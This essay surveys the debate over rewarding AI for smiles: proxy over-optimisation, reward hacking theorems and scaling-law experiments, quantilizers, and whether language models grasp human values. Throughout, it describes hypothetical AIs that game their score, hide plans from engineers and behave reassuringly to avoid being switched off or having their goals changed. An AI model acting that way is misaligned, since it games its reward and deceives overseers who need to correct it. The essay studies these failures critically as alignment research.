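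An AI trained to value smiles pleases its programmers while it is weak. Once it is a superintelligence with its own means of building things, Yudkowsky writes, it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile", and start making copies. More accurate labels won't help, because the wired face is a real human face with a real smile, and the AI's smile recogniser classifies it correctly. Maximising a proxy tends to produce strange results like this for mathematical reasons, and this example shows that a correct category of smile leaves out nearly everything that made smiles worth having.

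A commenter noticed that Yudkowsky had, if anything, understated the danger. If the machine's goal is the total number of smiles, the smiles it gets by pleasing its programmers are too few to matter, and its main reason to please them is to avoid being stopped. Suppose ten programmers each smile 100 times a day for ten years, for a total of 3.65 million smiles. If the machine could later produce a thousand trillion, then improving its chance of getting there by one in a million would be worth a billion smiles, about 270 times the programmers' total. The engineers could therefore learn almost nothing about the machine's goal from its good behaviour during those ten years. Yudkowsky had made the same point briefly in 2003.

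The critics' prediction depends on a machine that plans far ahead, as Hibbard's was meant to, and always values more smiles. A system that had only learned habits that earn smiles would have no long-term plan to hide.

Yudkowsky thought the 2004 revision would fail in the same way. He expected the machine to mass-produce whatever its concepts treated as programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make, and then to make hydrogen. This objection is less convincing than the wired face example, because the part of the revised design that acts would have a reason to corrupt the definition of happiness only if it valued its future score under the new definition. Hibbard hadn't ruled that out, but his design didn't necessarily work that way.

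### Shane Legg's objection

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, criticised the essay in its comments. He agreed that maximising happy faces was a bad goal, but disputed that a superintelligence would pursue it by confusing smiling faces with happy people. "It's not that stupid," he wrote. Legg defined intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and thought this required reliable, deep abstractions. He thought a machine could still turn the world into happy faces if that was its goal, but not because it had misunderstood.

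Yudkowsky repeated that the issue was classification. A superintelligence would know that the smile of someone with half their face burned off was unusual, but that wouldn't settle whether to count it. He also argued that if a superintelligence doesn't confuse smiles with happiness, as the objection claims, then rewarding it for smiles is a bad plan, because it will stay focused on smiles.

Legg also argued that the tank network learned from a small set of photographs with an obvious bias, while a superintelligence would learn from vast amounts of varied information. It should therefore form good models of happiness, kindness and wisdom, including the parts that people can't define. Engineers could then look inside it, find those models and make them its goals, which he suspected would not be very hard.

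Yudkowsky doubted that engineers would find the model they wanted. A machine that learns to predict people will learn what makes them say yes, and people say yes to cocaine and to bad arguments whose flaws they haven't spotted. To predict a yes, the machine doesn't need to know whether it is deserved. He compared this to predicting what a man will do if he believes there is a diamond in a locked safe. The prediction depends on the man's belief, but as long as he can't open the safe, it doesn't depend on whether the diamond exists. In the same way, the machine would model what people believe is right without needing to work out what they would conclude if they knew all the facts and had time to think.

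Legg thought this underestimated how much a learner picks up without any immediate use for it. He knew from the story of Socrates that hemlock was poisonous, although he had never seen the plant and didn't expect to need the information. He added that moral questions come up in soap operas, politics and phone calls from friends after a breakup, so nobody could understand human behaviour without understanding them. He also expected a superintelligence to read everything people had written about superintelligence, including the comments he was writing, and to work through the mistakes.

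Legg seems to have the stronger argument about whether a machine that learned widely would have a good model of human morality as it is. Yudkowsky's diamond example shows that a predictor doesn't need a model of the idealised version, but it doesn't show that the predictor wouldn't have one. Legg added that a machine with a good model of human ethics wouldn't necessarily take those ethics as a goal. Yudkowsky agreed with him on this, which is the point that matters most for Hibbard's plan.

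### Knowing and caring

We can divide the machine into three parts. A *world model* predicts the outcome of each possible action, the recogniser scores each predicted outcome, and a *planner* picks the action with the highest score. The machine *knows* a smile is fake if its world model contains that information, and it *cares* if the information changes the score.

Suppose a machine with a crude recogniser is considering three plans.

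| Plan | What the world model predicts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Help a million people to live well | People are content and smile often | 1 million |
| Wire ten million faces into smiles | People are in agony and their faces don't move | 10 million |
| Fill a warehouse with molecular smileys | Nobody is any happier, and the engineers are appalled | 100 quintillion |

The world model correctly predicts the outcome of every plan, including the agony and the engineers' reaction. The planner uses only the last column, so it chooses the warehouse. The engineers' reaction affects the plan only because they might switch the machine off, so a capable planner would keep the warehouse secret. A better world model makes this machine more dangerous, because the machine gets better at anticipating objections but gains no new reason to respect them.

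People also want things they know are substitutes. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that we keep photographs of our families in our wallets, sweeten drinks with chemicals that aren't sugar and watch television characters who aren't really our friends. Evolution gave us a taste for sweetness because sugar was useful, but we like the sweetness itself.

Yudkowsky later made the point by drawing on the philosopher David Hume's 1739 observation that no description of how things are tells us, on its own, how they ought to be. In *The Value Loading Problem*, Yudkowsky (2015) argued that a mind's beliefs don't determine its preferences. For any mind that prefers a galaxy full of happy creatures to one full of paperclips, we can describe another with the same beliefs and the opposite preference.

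This answers Hibbard's charge of contradiction without assuming that the machine is bad at categories. It also leaves open a solution that Hibbard came close to proposing. If the problem is that the world model's understanding of happiness never affects the score, engineers could try to connect the two, as Legg proposed. Unlike the 2001 plan, Legg's would let the intelligent machine learn what happiness is first, and then turn what it had learned into its goal.

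Rob Bensinger, who worked at the institute Yudkowsky had co-founded, made the strongest case against waiting that long. In a later discussion under the same essay, a reader argued that any AI smart enough to be dangerous would be smart enough to understand morality. Bensinger replied that the first dangerous AI would only need to program well enough to write a better version of itself, which would write a better one in turn. By the time some later version understood human values well, it would be too powerful for anyone to change its goals, and it would have no reason to change them itself.

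Much therefore depends on whether machines first learn what people mean by happiness or first become skilled programmers. If they understand happiness while engineers can still correct them, Legg's approach could work, though the engineers would still have to find the right concept inside the machine and make the planner use it. If programming skill comes much earlier, Bensinger is right and the understanding comes too late. None of them could settle this in 2008 or in the years just after, because no machine then had much of either ability.

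## Why does a measure of happiness fail when it is maximised?

Yudkowsky's wired faces would be a disaster even though the machine counts the smiles correctly. *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), gives an explanation that applies to far more than smiles.

### Three axes

Soares imagined describing every possible future with three numbers: how many human-shaped objects seem happy, their average size, and how much they matter morally on average. Almost all human experience lies in one small region of the space of futures these numbers describe, because nearly everything that has looked happy was a person about two metres tall whose life mattered. Within that region, more happy-looking objects means more happy people.

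Hibbard's 2001 goal specifies only how many things look happy, not their size or moral worth. A machine pursuing it has a reason to make them small and mindless, because that is how to make the most of them with the fewest resources. Soares expected such a machine to build easily made animatronics.

Soares compared this to linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan when the goal and all the limits are straight lines. In such a problem, there is always a best plan at a corner of the region of possible plans, where at least some quantities are at their limits. He offered this as an intuition, not a proof, because real goals and limits are seldom straight. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had already made the point in 2014, when he wrote that a system whose goal depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme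 values".

Suppose a machine has a budget of 100 and its score is the number of smiles.

| Way of getting smiles | Cost of each | Smiles for 100 | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve somebody's life | 10 | 10 | Ten people live better |
| Force a face into a smile | 1 | 100 | A hundred people suffer |
| Build a smiling mannequin | 0.01 | 10,000 | Nobody is any happier |

Suppose a machine is scored on how many smiles it produces. While it is weak, it can only produce them by improving patients' lives, so it spends its whole budget of 100 units that way. Each unit produces a tenth of a smile, and engineers who check the score against the patients find that the two agree perfectly. When the machine learns to force smiles, each unit produces a whole smile, so it moves the entire budget to forcing them. When it learns to build smiling mannequins, each unit produces 100 smiles, and it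 moves everything again. Its score has risen from 10 to 100 to 10,000, while the number of people it helps has fallen from ten to none.

The prices are invented, but the pattern needs only one way of faking a smile that costs less than improving a life. There usually is one, because improving a life means changing someone's health, work or company, while faking a smile means changing only what is scored. The pattern does depend on the prices being fixed. If every method of faking a smile grew more expensive the more the machine used it, the machine would stop once the next fake cost 10 by every method, and spend any money left on improving lives.

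### Why patches don't hold

Forbidding one bad method can leave others open. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) describes a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and has to turn that wish into a formula. The result tends to be what Bostrom calls *perverse instantiation*, in which the AI meets the stated goal in a way the programmer would reject. If the goal is to make us smile, the AI paralyses our facial muscles into permanent beaming smiles. If the programmer adds that it must not interfere directly with our facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If the programmer instead asks it to make us happy, it puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains.

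In the budget example, banning mannequins leaves forced smiles as the cheapest method, at 1 each. Suppose that stimulating the brain costs 2 and a drug costs 4. As the engineers ban one method after another, the machine switches to the cheapest one left, and the score falls from 10,000 to 100, then 50, then 25. The bans succeed only if they cover every method that costs less than 10, including those nobody has thought of.

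Soares illustrated the last difficulty with a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. No one had ruled this out, because no one had considered the board's tracks part of the problem. Soares concluded that it is unwise to build a system that searches for outcomes its makers would hate, even if they expect the search to find nothing.

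Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, acknowledge that most recorded cases of reward hacking are harmless and that engineers can typically fix a failure once they find it. But they doubt that anyone can list enough failures in advance for a system whose first serious failure could leave no chance to fix it.

### Goals that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general version of the budget example's result, one that doesn't depend on the example's particular prices. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each, but a robot's goal includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the features compete for them. If the robot's efforts settle down to a final state, every feature missing from its goal ends at its lowest possible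 value. Otherwise, the robot could reduce a missing feature slightly, use the freed resources to increase a feature in its goal, and score higher.

This outcome need not be terrible, because the lowest possible value of a feature may be tolerable. A further theorem gives two conditions under which it is terrible. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each further increase in a feature brings less benefit and takes more resources. The second is that some feature missing from the goal can fall low enough to be intolerable. When both hold, maximising a fixed, incomplete goal eventually leaves the person worse off than any level they name, whatever method the robot uses.

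Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the site's real value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers' goal includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being.

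| | Revenue, engagement | Diversity, well-being | Measured value | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The site improves at first because it had been neglecting revenue and engagement, so anyone who judged the goal by those early results would approve of it. After the best point, the measured value keeps rising while the real value drops below where it began. The damage stops there because the system in this example gains nothing by pushing well-being below zero. The harm from a machine that counts smiles has no such limit, because smiling people can be in agony.

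### When a proxy is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can be certain that raising the score on a proxy will never lower the score on the real goal. They call a proxy *hackable* if one policy, or way of behaving, can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the real goal.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the robot would rather clean the attic than the other two rooms together, although those are worth more to the owner, so the proxy is hackable. Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on that proxy while being worth less to the owner.

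The proxy is safe only if the robot always picks a definite set of rooms. Cleaning just the attic scores 1 and is worth 1. If the robot can also act at random, it could clean the kitchen for certain and the attic nine times out of ten. That plan scores only 0.9, because the kitchen adds nothing to the score, but it is worth 1.9. The robot would still choose to clean just the attic, which is the worse plan. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy in the same order as the real goal or gives them all the same score, which makes it useless. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't help. For a finite list of policies that don't all lead to the same behaviour, a useful and safe proxy always exists, though the designer would need to know a lot about the real goal to find it.

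By this standard every smile count, survey score and star rating is hackable, since none of them ranks lives perfectly. But the standard is extremely strict, as its inventors admit. A proxy for dishwashing counts as hackable because the robot could in principle solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, though a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover how to do that. The proof also assumes a finite number of situations and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. A hackable proxy could mislead, but whether it does depends on which policies the system finds.

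*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition. It counts an optimised system as reward hacking only if the system achieves the real goal less well than a base policy, such as typical human driving. For the hospital robot, the natural base policy is ordinary nursing. A robot that wired patients' faces into smiles would be reward hacking, but one that told too many jokes would not be if it still left patients slightly better off than ordinary nursing does. This weaker requirement makes guarantees possible. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the best policy for its repaired reward does no worse than the reference policy. This guarantee limits the harm but does not establish how much good the system does.

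### The curve that rises and falls

The theorems don't show how far a particular proxy can be optimised before it fails. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this with language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, a large "gold" reward model stood in for the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller proxy models. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

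One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. They measured how far this moved the system from its starting behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and wrote d for its square root. The gold score followed a simple curve:

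R = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d is 5, falls to zero when d is 10, and reaches −2.4 when d is 12, which is worse than not optimising at all. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout.

Best-of-n moves along this curve slowly, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Choosing from 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4, and choosing from 60,000 gives about 3.2. With the example's constants, reaching the peak would take about 200 billion answers to each question, so designers who use best-of-n may never see the downward half of the curve. Gao and colleagues derived their formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards.

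Training models against the proxy by reinforcement learning produced a different curve, d(α − β log d). The models had to move much further from the starting model to show either the gains or the losses. For both methods, β shrank as the proxy reward model grew, so larger reward models withstood more optimisation.

Two effects produce this shape, and the simpler one is noise. Suppose a patient's survey answer is her real satisfaction plus her mood that day, and the two are independent and vary equally. If a hospital adopts whichever care plan gets the best answers, on average only half the apparent gain is real. Selecting for even higher scores doesn't lower satisfaction, because each extra point on the survey still brings an average of half a point of satisfaction. Noise alone therefore makes the curve rise more slowly but can't make it fall, at least when both quantities follow normal distributions.

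The real value falls only if the link between the proxy and the real goal changes as the system encounters unfamiliar situations. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learned that longer answers are better, which was true in its training data but stops being true when answers become extremely long. They think this effect accounts for most of β. Molecular smiley faces are an extreme case of the same effect.

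Gao and colleagues treated the gold model as right by definition, so their experiments couldn't detect the gap that matters most for happiness, between what people choose and what is good for them. The language models were also too weak to manipulate their judges, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for systems that could do so.

The effect also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, using GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for the real goal. The curve used to describe the effect in reinforcement learning fitted these methods well too.

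More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a larger gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows as the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the divergence, whichever is smaller. In its pure form, this law implies that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the possible gain by about 40%, and that another thousandfold increase would add about a quarter. The experiments on the smallest models could hardly distinguish the square root of the logarithm from the logarithm itself, but they clearly ruled out anything much faster. A company therefore can't solve the problem by collecting more ratings of the same kind, because the distance it can usefully move a model from its starting point grows very slowly with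 the data.

### How much a safe goal would have to contain

All these experiments involve modest systems and modest harm. Marklund and colleagues consider the extreme case of a machine that knows exactly how its environment works and fully maximises a fixed goal about outcomes.

A humanoid robot with random settings falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. But a superintelligent robot with a random goal is dangerous because it is competent enough to rearrange the world to suit that goal, and hardly any such world would be good for us.

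Their main theorem gives the least information about people's values that a goal must contain if such a machine is to stay above a chosen level of safety. In the simplest version, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let s be the share of outcomes that are safe, v the chance of a safe outcome that the designer insists on, and a the probability that any particular outcome turns out to be possible. The goal must then contain at least this many bits:

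(1/a) × [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))]

If one outcome in a thousand is safe and the designer will accept an even chance, the part in square brackets comes to about 4 bits. The designer's favourite outcome will probably be impossible, so the goal also has to rank the next best, and so on, which is why the formula divides by a. If only one outcome in a billion is possible, specifying the goal takes about 4 billion bits. A person who compares two answers supplies at most one bit, so ratings alone would require about 4 billion comparisons, more than 10,000 times as many as in Aouad and colleagues' largest experiment. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far higher, since fully describing even one outcome could take terabytes.

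The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human values are related, so anyone who learns that we hate forced smiles can guess how we feel about forced laughter. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes come in clusters with the same value, and argue that the amount of information the goal needs stays large if similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. A goal that drew on everything people have written about what they value would also contain many more bits than one built from thumbs-up ratings. The theorem is a serious objection to maximising a simple measure of happiness, but a weaker one to maximising a goal based on a rich model of human life.

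### Machines that don't maximise

A machine need not maximise anything. In a footnote, Soares called "limited optimization" a promising line of research. People seldom maximise either. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's notes on Bostrom's chapter, cited the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people *satisfice*, meaning they choose something good enough and move on.

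In the budget example, a satisficing machine could aim for ten smiles and stop. It could meet this target with ten better lives at a cost of 100, ten forced smiles for 10, or ten mannequins for 0.1, and the target gives no reason to prefer the better lives. Satisficing doesn't correct a bad measure, but it limits the damage, since ten mannequins are a much smaller problem than a warehouse full of them.

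Bostrom doubted that this limit would hold. He imagined an AI whose goal is to make exactly ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can always become slightly more certain that there are ten by checking again, and then by building better instruments to check with. It could continue this indefinitely, even though its goal is small. The machine would also have to accept a reasonable probability of success, such as 95%, which commenters suggested along with limits on energy, computing time and the area in which it may act. One of them noted that Bostrom had considered similar restrictions and still thought it would be extremely difficult to contain such an AI.

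Skalse and colleagues list *quantilizers*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, among the alternatives to maximising a reward. A quantilizer chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction of normal behaviour. Suppose a hospital records the plans that its nurses follow, and the machine picks at random from the 1% that it expects to produce the most smiles. The machine will almost never build mannequins, because nurses don't. If one in 100,000 of the recorded plans would do terrible harm, the machine has at most a one in 1,000 chance of picking a harmful plan, even if all the harmful plans are in the top 1%.

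The protection weakens as the machine becomes more selective. If it picks from the top 0.01%, the chance of harm could be as high as one in ten. The risk also adds up over many decisions. Another limitation is that the machine can't find a treatment that no nurse would have tried.

Developers of language models similarly penalise a model for moving away from its starting behaviour, usually by subtracting from its reward a multiple of the KL divergence between its current and starting output distributions. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked no better than stopping training early, because the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. They cautioned that the result might be sensitive to their training settings.

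KL divergence is also a poor measure of danger. Suppose a care robot's starting model would sedate a patient for no good reason once in a million decisions, and training raises that to once in a thousand. The divergence from that change is about 0.006, while choosing the best of 60,000 answers produces about 10. A penalty on divergence would therefore barely discourage a thousandfold increase in wrongful sedation.

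Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, argue that the usual penalty is also too strict, because it constrains the probability of every word and so prevents useful changes along with harmful ones. They trained a reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict people's preferences. In its compressed representation, reward-hacked answers were outliers, far from the starting model's answers, and this pattern held across four language models and 15 datasets. Penalising that distance produced better models than the usual penalty did. But the researchers used GPT-4 to judge which answers were hacked and which models were better, so the results would not show any fault that GPT-4 missed. The method also depends on bad behaviour looking unusual, and quietly sedating a difficult patient may not look unusual.

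Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little a designer conveys about what people value, optimising some proxy to the right level does better than not optimising at all, as long as some of the starting behaviours are better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law, but it doesn't give a way to find that level. Gao and colleagues could see where their curve turned downwards because they had a gold score to plot, but nobody has a gold score for human happiness. Restraint that keeps a superintelligent machine close to familiar behaviour also gives up much of its main attraction, which is that it could do things people don't know how to do, such as curing cancer.

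Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two repairs that restrict what the robot may change instead of how strongly it optimises. One is to require the robot to leave every feature that its goal doesn't mention unchanged. Any gain in the measured value is then a real gain, but the designer must somehow make the robot protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. The other is to keep revising the goal so that it always covers the features people currently care about most. This reliably improves outcomes if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Gao and colleagues estimate a similar benefit from training new reward models on fresh human judgements as a system changes. However, this only reduces the loss that arises when the system's outputs differ from those the reward model was trained on, and doesn't remove the noise in people's answers. Revising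 the goal also requires that the robot never interfere with the people who revise it.

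## Have modern AI systems learned what a happy person is?

Large language models are closer to judging human happiness reliably than any system that existed when Yudkowsky wrote "Magical Categories". They learn by predicting text, including a great deal of what people have written about marriage, work, illness and boredom. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that the critics of plans like Hibbard's had overestimated how hard it would be to tell a machine what people value.

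### Barnett's case

Barnett distinguishes specifying human values from building a machine that knows them or one that cares about them. Engineers have *specified* human values if they have a function that takes a description of any outcome and returns a rating of how good it is. A machine may understand us perfectly and still lie or say nothing when we question it, whereas anyone who uses a specified function gets its output. Engineers could then, in principle, connect that function to a machine that plans.

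Barnett accepted that Yudkowsky and Soares had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, and that good answers from GPT-4 don't show that it cares about anyone. He claimed only that they had expected specifying human values to be hard, and that GPT-4 had nearly done it, to about the standard of an ordinary person.

He had good evidence that they expected this. Soares had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In one of Yudkowsky's early essays, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre. A genie grants the wish by throwing her out instead of carrying her to safety. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called it a fairly realistic picture of AI. GPT-4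 generally did what people meant rather than what they literally asked for.

"Magical Categories" also supports Barnett's reading. It describes the real problem as communicating a category such as "good", whose boundaries no set of training examples can fully mark out. This is a problem of specifying values, so the paper fits badly with the later position that motivation was always the only hard part.

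The essay also made fun of the idea that a neural network could learn chess from examples of winning and losing games. Eight years later DeepMind published AlphaGo, which played the harder game of Go. One of its networks chose moves without looking ahead, and it won 85% of its games against the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations for every move. AlphaGo at full strength also used search, so examples alone didn't produce the best player. But a network's built-in preferences among the categories that fit its data suited Go far better than Yudkowsky had expected, and the same has been true of language and pictures.

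Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, tried Yudkowsky's own test on a language model by asking it about the tiny molecular smiley face, and the model gave the answer that people would give. Defenders of the essay replied that training had rewarded the model for answers that human raters liked, so it would have said this whatever its goals were. That is a fair point about the model's goals, but it doesn't defend the 2008 essay on whether the model can tell such cases apart, which is what the essay's table was about.

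### The replies

Bensinger's detailed reply to Barnett drew on a 2016 talk by Yudkowsky. In the talk, programmers build an AI to produce smiles, and it does so by making people around it happy. When they make it smarter, it asks them in ordinary English whether it may inject people with heroin. They say no and add a penalty for giving people drugs. The AI then thinks of altering people's brains so that they make their own opiates, but it can now predict that the programmers would change its goal if they found out, so it keeps behaving reassuringly.

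The AI in the story holds conversations and models its programmers' minds, so it has no trouble with language. Bensinger argued that a goal that works well under weak optimisation tends to break under strong optimisation, and that Yudkowsky chose smiles because the goal is simple enough for an audience to see how it breaks. More complicated goals would also break, in ways that are harder to foresee.

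Bensinger also asked what Barnett's function would add, since engineers can already ask people what they think of an outcome. One answer is that a language model can make many more judgments than a person can. If a goal needed 4 billion comparisons, as in the example from Marklund and colleagues' theorem, a person making one every ten seconds without sleep would take more than 1,200 years. Many copies of a model could finish quickly, but they would all repeat the model's mistakes.

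Soares thought Barnett had misunderstood which part of the problem was hard. GPT-4 may know what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but that knowledge isn't enough to identify a goal that would still be good after a superintelligence had pursued it as far as possible. He thought ordinary people couldn't identify such a goal either, at least not directly. Their ability to judge dilemmas doesn't capture everything that makes a future good.

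Soares preferred *indirection*, in which engineers would have the machine work out what careful people would want, rather than describe what is good themselves. Barnett was willing to count indirect methods as ways of specifying values too, and thought a future GPT could use them as well as people could. Soares disagreed because he thought small flaws in a model's picture of how people reason could lead to large differences in what it finally recommended. Barnett asked him to name something people could do in specifying values that models would not be able to do by, say, 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1991, asking it what a superintelligent machine should do, and seeing whether it came up with indirection unaided. He admitted that this test measured the relevant ability only loosely.

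The two disagreed less than their argument suggests. Soares said that specifying values was less than a fifth of the problem, and not all that hard if it can be done indirectly. He said most of the difficulty was in getting a machine to pursue any chosen goal. So GPT-4 made progress on the part he considered smaller.

Bensinger had warned that a dangerous AI might learn to program long before it understood human values, leaving no time to give it better goals. He later conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 and GPT-4 did before it could match people in general science. Engineers therefore had a model with a decent grasp of happiness while they could still retrain it freely. This removes one of the better reasons to think that Legg's plan, to find the concept inside the machine and make it the goal, would come too late, but engineers would still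 need a way to carry it out.

### The typical face and the highest-scoring face

A dispute about pictures of faces shows what a learned concept can and can't do. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, pointed out that image generators had learned to draw complete, convincing human faces although nobody had given them a list of what a face must include. She suggested that a machine might learn human values just as completely. Soares replied that if you ask such a system for the most face-like thing possible, you don't get a face.

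Whether he was right depends on the system. An image generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Setting all the numbers to zero gives roughly the most typical picture it can make, and when someone tried this with a generator called StyleGAN2-ADA, the result was an ordinary human face. A recogniser turns a picture into a score, and anyone can then search for the picture with the highest score.

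Searches of this kind often produce strange results. In 2015, Google's DeepDream program altered photographs step by step to activate parts of an image recogniser more strongly, and it filled clouds and fields with eyes and dogs' heads. The same year, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune evolved images that looked to people like static or abstract patterns, but that leading recognisers labelled as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence. Training on deliberately misleading pictures makes recognisers harder to fool, but researchers have struggled to make one that withstands every such search.

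A machine that considers many plans and carries out the best-scoring one is searching for whatever a recogniser scores highest, while a machine that imitates what people usually do is sampling from a generator. Molecular smileys and wired faces come from the first kind of machine. The same difference applies to essays. The most probable essay under a language model may be a single word, and searching for an excellent one requires a reliable judge of quality.

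Many systems combine the two. They generate pictures but favour those that a recogniser scores highly. In a simple version, the chance of producing a picture x is proportional to

g(x) × e^(λ·s(x))

Here g(x) is the probability that the generator produces picture x on its own, s(x) is the recogniser's score, and λ is how strongly the system favours high scores. When λ is 0, the system samples from the generator. As λ grows, it approaches a pure search for the highest score. The same formula describes the optimal system when engineers penalise KL divergence from normal behaviour, with λ equal to 1 divided by the penalty's coefficient.

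Suppose that ordinary faces score 10, and that a meaningless pattern, which the generator produces once in a billion pictures, mistakenly scores 50.

| λ | Share of pictures that are the meaningless pattern |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 0.25 | 1 in 45,000 |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.75 | 99.99% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a system can look safe while engineers increase the pressure, then fail almost completely after a small further increase. The failure point depends on how much the recogniser overrates the pattern, so engineers who have never seen the pattern can't calculate that point. If the pattern scored 90, for example, half the pressure would be enough to cause the failure.

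Guided generators make good pictures, so Grace's supporters could reply that a planner built the same way might make good plans. This is true as long as the desired result is fairly typical, and faces are very common in the generator's training pictures. One of Soares's defenders predicted that a generator trained on every sort of picture except faces would struggle to make a decent face, however much the recogniser guided it. A cure for ageing or a world without poverty is more like the missing faces than an ordinary photograph, so a planner that has to stay close to familiar plans may never reach either.

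A system that perfectly recognised what people approve of wouldn't solve this either. Even careful human judges inspecting each outcome could mistake a convincing stage set for a thriving town. When the real thing is very difficult, faking it may be easier, and a search for high ratings will then find the fake without any intention to deceive. To prevent this, fooling the judges would have to be at least as hard as doing the task.

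In present-day training, the reward model acts as the recogniser. The evidence on reward models, including Gao and colleagues' falling curve and the outliers that Miao and colleagues found, matches the warnings about search. These failures are small compared with a galaxy full of smileys, but they show that a model can process ordinary language very well and usually recognise good answers, yet still produce a score that is unsafe to maximise.

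The usual remedy is to retrain the recogniser as the system changes. Another participant in the argument predicted that if engineers froze the recogniser used to train an image generator but kept training the generator, its faces would become less and less human. Hibbard's 2001 design also used a fixed recogniser.

### What would a reward for smiles teach?

All of this assumes the machine pursues the score. Turner questioned that assumption in *Seriously, what goes wrong with "reward the agent when it makes you smile"?* (2022). He imagined a large neural network that already knows a great deal about the world and controls a robot body. You watch it through a webcam and press a reward button whenever its actions make you smile. Its training tasks gradually get harder until it is generally intelligent.

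If you train a robot by pressing a button whenever you smile, one common prediction is that it will kill you and press the button forever. Another is that it will paralyse your face into a smile. Turner thought both were guesses about what the network would learn from training. Pressing the button strengthens whatever led up to the smile, such as telling a joke when near a person. Enough of this training might produce many habits that suit particular situations, with no single goal behind them.

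Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues more generally that reward works by "chiseling cognition into the agent's network", not by specifying which outcomes the network should prefer. When somebody eats pizza with friends, for example, the taste triggers reward in the brain, and the brain strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the pizza. The person comes to like pizza and evenings with friends. To test whether an agent is after reward, Turner asks whether it would reliably choose reward without the pizza over pizza without the reward. For the care robot, the choice would be between writing a high number into its score file while the patient lies unattended and helping the patient while the score stays at zero.

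Turner thought that something would probably go wrong, though he could imagine stories in which things end badly but not horribly. He was 80% confident that it's very hard to train an agent that wants only the things people usually mention in these stories, such as the number of happy people or the amount of reward. He thought the agent would likely also care about something like "how often I have to look at a cube in a blue room".

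The main objection was that training favours compact solutions. A network with a few simple goals and a general ability to pursue them takes less room than one with a separate habit for every situation, so training should tend to produce such goals. The goals needn't be smiles or reward, but they would have to match the reward almost perfectly during training. Turner and others replied that a compact network could equally well contain something that produces different goals in different circumstances, and that people, the one known case of general intelligence, don't make every choice with a single aim in mind. The argument depends on whether a single goal is simpler for a network than a bundle of habits, which neither side had measured.

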